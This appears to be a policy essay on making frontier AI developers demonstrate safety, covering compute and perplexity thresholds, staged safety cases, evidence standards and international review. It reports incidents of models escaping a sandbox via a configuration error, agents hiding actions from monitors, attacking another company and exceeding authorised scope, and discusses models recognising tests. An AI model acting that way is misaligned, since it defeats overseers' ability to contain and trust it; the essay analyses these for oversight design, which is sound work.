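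Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear abruptly. Those who think so can point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. According to *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute and substantially changed the risk. Sceptics reply that a smooth improvement can look like a jump when testers give credit only for complete success. For example, if an attack takes 32 steps, a model that completes each step with 90 per cent probability finishes the attack about 3 per cent of the time, while one that completes each step with 98 per cent probability finishes it 52 per cent of the time.

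If the sceptics are right that success per step improves smoothly, testers can measure it in smaller models and forecast when the whole attack will become feasible. But this works only for tasks that someone has already thought of and divided into steps. And attacks on a bank, for example, could still start succeeding suddenly, even if the improvement behind them was gradual.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it hard to rely on any stated limit on AI capabilities. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) reported that AI systems had reached human performance on many new benchmarks much faster than expected, and that events had quickly falsified many prominent claims about what AI could not do. It concluded that AI no longer had the stable, well-understood limitations it once did. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than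 a year when, in 2026, it moved to a model at about 0.76 and solutions began arriving one after another. A developer with a long record of test results can therefore be surprised by its next model, although the underlying skill may not have improved suddenly, since each problem is either solved or not.

### Why compute thresholds age

Draft treaties rely on training compute because inspectors can estimate it before a model exists, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

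Better algorithms are one reason a fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to supervise many more developers. An early draft of OpenAI's safety policy instead required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time *effective* compute doubled, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute includes the gains from better algorithms, so at Scher and colleagues' rate it would double about every seven and a half months even if a company bought no more chips. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on the company's own account of its algorithms.

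Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability to a base model, and a threshold that counts only pretraining compute misses that gain. From OpenAI's figures, thezvi infers that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that most of its progress in those years came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Counting the operations used in reinforcement learning as well would be better, but one of those operations may add much more or much less ability than one used in pretraining, so the same number of operations would not represent the same danger in both.

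### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare. In his account, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. Benchmarks soon become too easy and have to be replaced, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Because perplexity measures the result of pretraining, it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not.

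He was particularly worried about AI systems helping to improve pretraining. The field has often missed simple ideas for years, and he thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances "as soon as 2027", much as it did in mathematics. He wrote that OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026 mostly because of long-term research and spending on compute, but that AI had already contributed to the design of its newest models. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, though probably not enough to keep pace. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit.

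Pachocki therefore wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to state exactly what they must achieve before going beyond it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses such a model.

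OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy on 30 November 2026, in a statement that, according to Anews, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote together. OpenAI proposed two principles for common standards among developers:

1. There should be evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques earn more confidence and as human abilities grow.
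2. Progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

The principles require different things. Altman and Brockman justified the limits by arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if it were far beyond human understanding, so a developer could not exceed such a limit merely by proving that its model was aligned. The second principle requires developers to demonstrate safety, which puts the burden of proof on them. It does not set a standard of proof, since "sufficient" could mean almost anything, and the authors acknowledged that interpreting the standards would take some judgement.

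The proposal describes perplexity, used with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The proposal also calls for standards that accommodate different technical approaches, limit misuse by outsiders and apply consistently. OpenAI wants the standards to be shared because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone, and it gave its own pause in training in September as an example. It said society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Greek technology site Infocom notes that the text does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

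Used this way, perplexity would determine when a developer has to prove that a model is safe, but it would not itself be the proof. Scaling laws suit this purpose because they let a developer forecast perplexity fairly well, and so know before a training run that the model will probably cross the threshold. A test of dangerous capabilities gives its result only after the run. There are still four objections to this approach.

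The figures are hard to compare between developers because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character text equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one developer divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they report losses of 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the length of the text instead gives both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure, bits per byte. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure for its MAI-2 Base model, 0.819, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let it use the test data. Thezvi thinks that figures from a single developer are useful even without comparisons, because they show how fast its models are improving. They would be enough for an early warning but not for a limit that applies to all developers.

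Infocom, citing TechCrunch, points out that third parties cannot verify the scores Pachocki reported on OpenAI's private codebase. The test data was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Developers normally want a low perplexity, but under a binding limit they would benefit from a high one. A company could choose test data that its model predicts badly, so someone else should choose the data and run the test.

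**Perplexity does not measure gains from reasoning.** Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. A company approaching the limit could spend its money on reinforcement learning instead and produce a more dangerous model with the same perplexity. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's statement would have to detect the added danger, but Altman and Brockman did not name them.

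Evenly spaced loss thresholds could allow increasingly large jumps in ability. Pachocki points out that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and that small reductions near this floor correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same step removes 13 per cent.

Developers would have to show monitorability for a model they have not yet trained, which is difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Testers can measure this in an existing model by provoking bad behaviour and counting how often the monitor catches it. If it caught all of 300 examples, they could claim a miss rate below 1 per cent for behaviour of that kind. But models have been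 getting harder to monitor, so the result might overstate how reliably the monitor would work on the next model.

Some evidence about how well a model's reasoning can be monitored is available before the model is trained. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down. The amount depends on the model's design, so a developer could report it with its plan for the training run. A design that allowed much more hidden reasoning would be a warning before training began. A low result would show only that the design leaves less room for hidden reasoning, and the model might still write misleading reasoning.

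### Proof in stages

Since so little is certain before a training run, a developer could demonstrate safety in stages. It would submit a provisional safety case before the run, test the model at checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), and commit in advance to a rule for stopping. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise want safety cases to run from development until after release. The provisional case would only have to show that training is safe as far as the next checkpoint, which is a much smaller claim than that the finished model will be safe.

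Checkpoints must be close enough together that a new ability cannot develop fully between them. If an ability emerges over a threefold increase in effective compute, testing at every fourfold increase could miss its emergence entirely, while testing at every doubling would include at least one test partway through. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's spacing to Anthropic's for this reason. More frequent testing costs more, and a test that takes three weeks may finish after the model has reached the next checkpoint, so a strict rule would pause training during testing.

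A stop rule might require the developer to halt if the loss fell below the forecast range, a test reached an early-warning threshold, monitors caught too few planted failures, or an alarm remained unexplained. The developer should write the rule before the run, because by the time a problem appears, it will have spent a great deal of money and may find reasons to continue. Early company policies already included parts of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes tests during training and conditions for halting development when precautions are insufficient.

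OpenAI began to use a version of staged proof in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's caution to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had attacked another company during a test, and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. It held its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Small runs use less compute and can reveal a badly designed task or a gap in monitoring, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards will hold, since a smaller model may fail to escape from a system that a larger one could break.

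After another incident, OpenAI proposed making this a general requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

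The guidelines cover the model, the systems that contain it and the people in charge. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- check training tasks for ways to cheat, and avoid rewarding a model that finds one
- track whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further progress
- keep the model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise what it is thinking
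- use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox, the closed environment that holds the model
- store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them
- monitor the run live and pause it automatically before a dangerous action leads to harm.

Thezvi adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines call for written dissents, the ability to return to an earlier version, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and would count a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. He considers the list much better than current practice but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

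The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out pretraining, where Pachocki expects the most surprising new abilities to originate. This is partly reasonable, because a base model in the middle of pretraining is not yet taking actions with tools, and the developer can examine it before the next stage. But someone could steal the base model, and an agreement meant to require proof before a dangerous model exists would need a separate requirement for pretraining.

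By November, OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a model that had been in research, and another before release. During research, when it has least reason to trust the model, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. The review before employees use a model cannot anticipate every problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

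OpenAI's rule for alarms also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Almost all of the delay comes from noticing and judging the problem. Many copies of a model running at once can do a lot in an hour, so the safety case has to show that containment would hold until someone gave the order to stop.

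A stop rule also doesn't help if the monitor misses the violation. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days in September after one used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will now assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and outside assessors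 can get access to checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. With that access, they could test whether the monitor catches violations before a stop rule depends on it.

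## Which standards of evidence could be met

A law that requires developers to demonstrate safety must set a standard of evidence. Possible standards range from mathematical proof, the strictest, to a comparison with models already on the market. The table lists them in that order and shows whether each could be met for a general-purpose frontier model in late 2026.

| Standard | What the developer hands in | Could a frontier model pass today? |
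|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A formal description of the world, a formal safety rule and a proof that a computer can check | No, though some of the software around the model could |
| Numerical limit on risk | A calculation of the probability of harm | On paper, but half the figures would be opinions |
| Safety case that independent reviewers accept | A structured argument with its evidence | Possibly, for restricted uses |
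| No sign of the capability after a prescribed search | Test records, a list of assumptions and a safety margin | For some capabilities, if the regulator accepts assumptions that nobody can fully justify |
| No greater risk than existing models | A comparison with named models | Usually |

The same example can illustrate all five. A developer wants to release a general assistant whose many uses include answering questions about laboratory biology.

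### Mathematical proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a proof would involve. Bengio and Russell, two of the founders of IDAIS, are among the 17 authors. The developer would need three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
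- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept either an absolute proof or a sound upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution.

The method suits an AI system that controls traffic lights. The world model describes how long vehicles take to clear a junction, and the specification forbids green lights for crossing traffic until they have cleared it. To be cautious, the engineers assume that every vehicle is as slow as the slowest lorry. They can then put a small program between the AI and the lights to block any forbidden command, and prove that it works without having to understand the AI itself.

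Safety would be much harder to prove for the biology assistant. Its specification might be that it never substantially increases anyone's ability to make a pathogen. Checking that would require a world model that includes what each user already knows, what equipment they own and what they could combine with the answer. The same advice on growing cells can help both a student and someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer could make the proof easy by treating every answer about biology as dangerous, but the assistant would then refuse every question about biology.

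Critics also object that a proof applies only to the world as it was modelled. Engineers who proved software correct long assumed that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014, researchers showed that reading one row of a memory chip many times could alter data in the next row, and others soon used this to take control of computers. The proofs were still valid, but their assumption about the hardware was false. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such doubt by letting a developer use several world models, or a probability distribution over them. Someone then has to choose the probabilities, so the result still depends on the kind of judgement that a proof was supposed to replace.

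Since 2024, the verifier has advanced far more than the other two components. In *AI #196*, an issue of the thezvi newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a regulator could accept such a proof even from an AI system it did not trust. But the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A theorem about the biology assistant would contain the whole world model, and people would still have to decide whether that model was true.

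Theory can help a regulator without producing a complete proof. According to Reed's summary of a podcast episode with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, useful results might show that one family of algorithms works against a particular obstacle while another fails. A regulator could then reject any safety case that relied on a method with a proven flaw, which is much easier than judging whether a whole model is safe.

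No general-purpose frontier model could meet this standard now. A developer could prove properties of smaller components, such as the software that isolates a model from the internet. The specification has to cover how people configure that software, because the OpenAI model that reached the internet in September did so through a configuration error.

### A number for the risk

Supporters of numerical limits, such as Wasil and colleagues, take nuclear power as their model, and the Venice signatories wanted the safety case itself to be quantitative. The developer would submit a calculation, which usually starts with a list of the routes to harm. It breaks each route into steps, multiplies the probabilities of the steps and adds up the results for all the routes.

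For misuse of the biology assistant by its own users, the calculation might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts to make a pathogen each year, worldwide | 10 |
| Chance that an attacker uses this model and defeats its safeguards | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the model's help turns failure into success | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a successful attempt kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 |
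| Expected disasters per year | 1 in 1,000 |

The developer then adds the other routes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, after which all ten attackers could use the model. That route contributes 0.05 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000, and raises the total risk by half. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' example was one in ten million, so the assistant's risk is 15,000 times the limit.

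Testers can inform the second and third estimates, at least roughly, by paying people to attack the safeguards and by running trials like the 2025 biology study. That study's results, however, were compatible with either a large benefit or a large handicap. The developer would have to ask intelligence analysts and biologists about the number of attackers and the deadliness of their weapons, since there have been very few such attacks.

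If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result for the first route could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of nine is more typical, which still leaves a range from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 110. To bring the first route under the limit through better safeguards alone, the developer would have to claim that only one attacker in 100,000 gets through. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 300,000 failed attacks by people as varied and determined as real criminals.

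A regulator can learn from the calculation without believing the total. In this example, it shows that protecting the weights matters about half as much as stopping users who defeat the safeguards, so a developer that worked only on refusals would leave a third of the risk in place.

The risk that an AI system escapes human control is even harder to calculate, because nobody can list the steps with confidence. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in the first of his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that there was no quantitative model to use and no class of similar events to count, so any figure "is an expression of someone's subjective opinion". According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he estimated in September that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control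 was 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, and called these personal judgements. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of one in 100,000 for loss of control. Even if Christiano's one-year estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be 40 times that limit.

His estimate covers the whole industry, and a single developer could reply that its own model contributes very little. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the right choices can make the risks very small, though never precisely zero. That supports a numerical limit over a proof, but a regulator can't check a standard as vague as "very small". A developer could submit a number today for a regulator to compare with a limit, but two honest teams working from the same tests could reach answers a hundred times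 apart.

### A safety case that reviewers accept

A safety case can combine proofs, calculations, test results and expert opinion, so it does not have to reduce everything to a single number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in a safety case into types. The developer of the biology assistant could claim that it is safe outright, that it is safe under certain constraints, such as use only by licensed laboratories, or that it is safe because of what it can and cannot do. A constrained claim is usually the easiest to support, and a regulator can check whether the developer keeps to the constraints.

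Clymer and colleagues described sixteen arguments that could go into a safety case. They rated each by whether a developer could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three criteria. The best were monitoring, making a model reason in written steps that people can check, and testbeds, in which evaluators try out their methods on artificial examples of dangerous models. These arguments all depend on the developer being able to catch bad behaviour, and models have been getting harder to monitor.

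In 2025, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed a broader approach called the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case is balanced if it treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and acknowledges the trade-offs between them. It is integrated if it combines the technical evidence with the social setting in which people will use the system. It is grounded if it follows established safety practice by considering context and matching effort to risk. A hospital that bought the biology assistant would have to consider whether tired doctors would notice its mistakes, which testing the model alone would not reveal. For a treaty about mass casualties, however, the balance could be a weakness, because a developer should not be able to offset the risk of an epidemic with good marks for fairness.

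Safety cases have sometimes failed seriously in other industries. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that an independent adviser had approved the case without checking it properly. He also found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. Such confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is hard to avoid in a document meant to reach a particular conclusion, especially if the author wants to sell the product. Haddon-Cave recommended the name "risk case" to remind authors to look for risks.

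An AI regulator could reduce the bias by paying a separate team to write the best case against release and judging it alongside the case for release. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a related proposal, calling for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, where people dispute the assumptions, or where incentives threaten a credible review. All three conditions apply to frontier models. It also proposes basing the required evidence partly on whether mistakes can be reversed. By that rule, a developer that kept the biology assistant on its own servers would need less evidence than one that published the weights.

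A developer could probably write an acceptable safety case for a restricted use now, relying more on limited access, monitoring and containment than on the model's tendency to behave well. The external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case found poorly defined terms and unresolved objections, which suggests that the first cases for unrestricted release to millions of people would fail.

### A prescribed search for the capability

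A regulator could avoid some of this dispute by turning the inability argument into a rule that sets the testing effort in advance. The developer would have to give the testers a version of the model without safety training, a fixed budget, a fixed number of expert hours and permission to fine-tune. If the testers found no sign of the dangerous capability and the model scored below the threshold by a specified margin, the developer could sell it.

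Its weakness is that criminals do not have to follow the prescribed method. The regulator would therefore need to base the budget on what attackers can spend and update it as prices fall and tools improve.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would also make developers state what their tests take for granted. For the biology assistant, the developer would have to declare that:

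- it has thought of all the important ways to misuse the model
- the harmless laboratory tasks in its tests predict performance on the dangerous ones
- its testers drew out the model's abilities well enough.

If a developer used tests of its current model to forecast what its next model could do, it would have to state the assumptions behind that forecast. Reviewers could then challenge each one separately. For example, a virologist who has never seen the model can judge whether the laboratory tasks are realistic.

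Requiring developers to justify their assumptions, and not only declare them, makes the proposal much stricter. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot justify many of these assumptions well at present, and that a law based on such tests should halt development when the justification is inadequate. Most developers could declare their assumptions within weeks, which would show the public how much the tests leave out, but few frontier models would pass if developers also had to justify them. As a middle course, a regulator could accept an unproven assumption only where the margin was large enough to absorb an error in it.

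Whether a developer could meet this standard also depends on the capability. OpenAI could not meet it for GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, since its own tests showed that the model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic could submit its finding that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the threshold for novel biological weapons, and the dispute would be about whether its proxy tasks were appropriate.

### No worse than what people can already get

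Under the most lenient standard, a developer would have to show only that a new model does not add to the risk from models that already exist. The developer would submit a comparison, which might show that the biology assistant gives volunteers no more help than a rival's model that anyone can buy. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this approach, known as marginal risk, in assessing models with public weights. They said assessors should consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with other technology, such as a search engine.

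Comparing the risk with and without a developer's model avoids some hard problems, such as estimating the number of terrorists, which is the same in both cases. The comparison can also improve safety when a new version would replace an older one with weaker safeguards. An absolute limit might block the replacement and leave the older model in use.

American regulators use a similar rule for many medical devices, which companies can sell if they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. DePuy's ASR hip implant went on sale in the United States this way, and the company recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. When each new device is compared with the one before it, small differences can add up until the latest device is very different from the first.

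The same drift would be much faster in AI. If regulators let each new model be 10 per cent riskier than the last, and developers released one every two months, the accepted risk would triple in two years. A fixed baseline, such as the models on sale when a treaty took effect, would prevent this, but it would also turn the comparison into an absolute limit. The standard also ignores total risk, since ten equally risky models that reach ten different groups of people may cause ten times as much harm as one.

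Most new models could meet this standard because they are weaker than the best model already available. The leading developer would have the most trouble, since it has no stronger model to compare its own with. It would have to argue that better safeguards outweigh its model's greater ability, which would again require a safety case. After one dangerous model is released, the standard would be easy for other developers to meet.

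### A model that failed its developer's own test

OpenAI gave an example of a private standard in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A model with this fault might, when asked to repair one program, also change another without permission.

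The decision shows that a developer can hold back a finished model, and that a standard can cover behaviour as well as ability. It was easier than many decisions that a duty to demonstrate safety would require, because the tests had found a fault and OpenAI did not have to hold back a model merely for lack of proof that it was safe. It would be harder to decide about a model that behaves well in every test when nobody knows how many faults the tests would have missed.

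According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. The failure therefore delayed the next public version by weeks but did not end the model line. A treaty could aim for the same result if it required a second attempt to meet the same test as the first. Otherwise a developer could change the test until a model passed.

OpenAI wrote this standard, ran the tests and judged the outcome itself. A law would have to set a numerical threshold for "reliably", and that threshold would depend on how widely people used the model. If the model exceeded its permissions once in 10,000 tasks, a full release handling 10 million tasks a day would produce 1,000 violations daily, while a trial limited to 1,000 tasks a day would produce about one every ten days. A regulator could reasonably allow the trial and refuse the full release.

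### Evidence before standards

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the debate has moved too early to checking companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies do not yet make claims precise enough to verify or disprove, and that none makes public claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

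She does want shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and between countries. But she thinks the people writing them need to know beforehand how large the risk currently is, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. She would therefore have outside investigators spend less time testing the claims in a safety case and more time doing ordinary science, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

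Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Companies could copy each other's safety methods and see whether they work. They rarely can now, because it is legally and socially hard for competitors to share details in private. Scientists outside the companies could help set the standards, and they would gain much less than company staff from moving fast. Other experts could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She accepts that some things will have to stay private. METR published the methods behind its report on the Hugging Face attack, but not its prompts or code.

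This list leaves out the risks of publication. A detailed account of how a monitor works would help someone trying to evade it, and a full report on a biology test could serve as a guide to misuse. Independent auditors with access to confidential material could cover these parts, but the public would have to trust their judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid. It would be reasonable to publish the methods and results, and to let only auditors see the details that would help an attacker.

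Her argument can also be reversed. Companies have little reason to make precise claims while nothing depends on them, and a duty to demonstrate safety would give them one. Regulators could start with a weak standard that mainly produced evidence, such as a requirement to declare assumptions and publish results, then use what they learned to write a stronger one. This would fit her order of events better than waiting for voluntary publication. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to develop and follow common technical standards, but the promise will mean little until someone can specify those standards.

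Christiano addressed the subject in the last of his three lectures, on 11 November. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) lists scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation as its themes. Rob Wiblin's introduction to the text of the lectures presents shared standards as one part of a programme that also includes transparency and a slower pace. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. Like Cotra, he worries about private evidence. Infobae reports his complaint that the companies hold the key information. He said that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic with private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

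Cotra emphasizes the need for evidence so that people can write standards, while Christiano stresses his doubt that the present system would notice trouble in time to use them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance were "probably not mature enough to notice" when things started to go wrong. If he is right, a shared standard agreed this year would show how little evidence of safety developers can provide, and protection would have to come from a slower pace of development.

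According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, a developer that relied on one approach could not meet even "more likely than not", the lowest standard that courts use. Several approaches together might do better. If three independent methods each had a 40 per cent chance of working, and only one needed to work, the chance of success would be 78 per cent. But methods that share a weakness, such as reliance on a model's written reasoning, would tend to fail together.

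### Is the duty a ban under another name?

Opponents of the duty say that a standard nobody can meet is a ban, and that its supporters should call it one. For general-purpose frontier models, this objection applies to mathematical proof, and to any numerical limit as low as those in the literature if regulators insist on evidence for the inputs. It does not apply to a comparison with existing models, which developers could meet. Whether it applies to the two standards in between depends on how the drafters treat assumptions that nobody can yet justify.

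A regulator that has to refuse everyone will also come under great pressure to approve some models. It might accept documents that only look like proof, as happened with the Nimrod, or exempt some developers. Either would be worse than an honest ban, because the public would believe the models had been shown to be safe. Approval would also depend more on a company's political connections than on its evidence.

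Some supporters reply that stopping development is the intention. Barnett and Thiergart say that development should halt if developers cannot justify their assumptions, and MIRI, where they worked, wants a halt anyway. This reply is honest and consistent, but anyone who accepts it has to defend a halt on its merits, and a state that signed the treaty expecting a licensing system would have reason to feel misled. Others prefer to legislate an explicit ban. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, dated 23 September 2026, which is listed in the references of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

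Requiring developers to meet a currently impossible standard would still differ from a ban, because a scientific advance could let them meet it without a new law. This difference matters only if such an advance is plausible while the rule is in force. Better elicitation or stronger containment is plausible in that time, but a formal description of everything people might do with an assistant's answers is much less so.

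Other supporters would raise the standard as the danger increases. The Venice signatories proposed two tiers, with limited testing below an early-warning threshold and a safety case above it. A third tier could cover systems that people cannot evaluate. These would need something close to proof of safety, so they would stay off the market for now. The ban would then cover only the systems that most worry its supporters, and the developer of the biology assistant would face a demanding test that it could pass.

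The tiers would not remove the objection to the top tier, which developers might reach soon. They would also give companies a reason to stay below each boundary, so a company might train a model to stop just short of one. But they would make the disagreement more precise, since a critic would have to say which tier was too strict and why. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for having the option to restrain development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it, which is a reason to build the system before anyone needs its strictest part. The paper sees the hard questions as whether restraint would be feasible and desirable in practice.

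A rule can also carry an end date. If the strictest tier lapsed every two years unless states renewed it, critics could not call it a permanent ban, and states would have to re-examine the evidence each time. But the rule could also lapse through inattention or an unrelated dispute. With a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. States could avoid this by keeping the rule in force unless they voted to end it, but critics would then have less reason to believe it would end.

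Ending a pause when a condition is met is better than ending it on a set date, if inspectors can check the condition. According to Patel, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. A developer could meet that condition with known methods, and hired attackers could test whether it had. Meeting it would show that the developer could stop without having its work stolen, but not that any model was safe. The evidence could support this claim, which is weaker than what any of the five standards requires.

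## Who would judge the evidence, and what states and companies accept so far

Whatever standard of evidence a treaty adopted, someone would have to decide whether a developer had met it. States could have national authorities judge the developers in their own countries and recognise each other's decisions, have an international body audit those authorities, or have an international body judge every case itself.

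### National decisions and international ones

Mutual recognition needs the fewest new institutions, and the scientists who met in Venice asked states to work towards it. If the American authority accepted a safety case for the biology assistant, the EU and Japan would let the assistant onto their markets without repeating the review. The EU and the United States already have a more modest arrangement for medicines, in which they rely on each other's inspections of drug factories but each decides which drugs to approve. AI authorities could likewise begin by sharing test results and making their own decisions, since states will probably find it easier to agree on what a test found than on how much risk to accept.

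Countries that recognise each other's decisions also accept the mistakes of the weakest authority. Suppose each of five authorities wrongly accepts an unsound safety case 5 per cent of the time, and a developer may try them one after another. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will accept the unsound case. Making each developer apply in its home country would stop it from shopping around, but a home authority may want its country's leading company to succeed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, handles such problems. Its assessment bodies review each other's work, and no jurisdiction may repeat a test, so none can use extra testing to shut out foreign goods.

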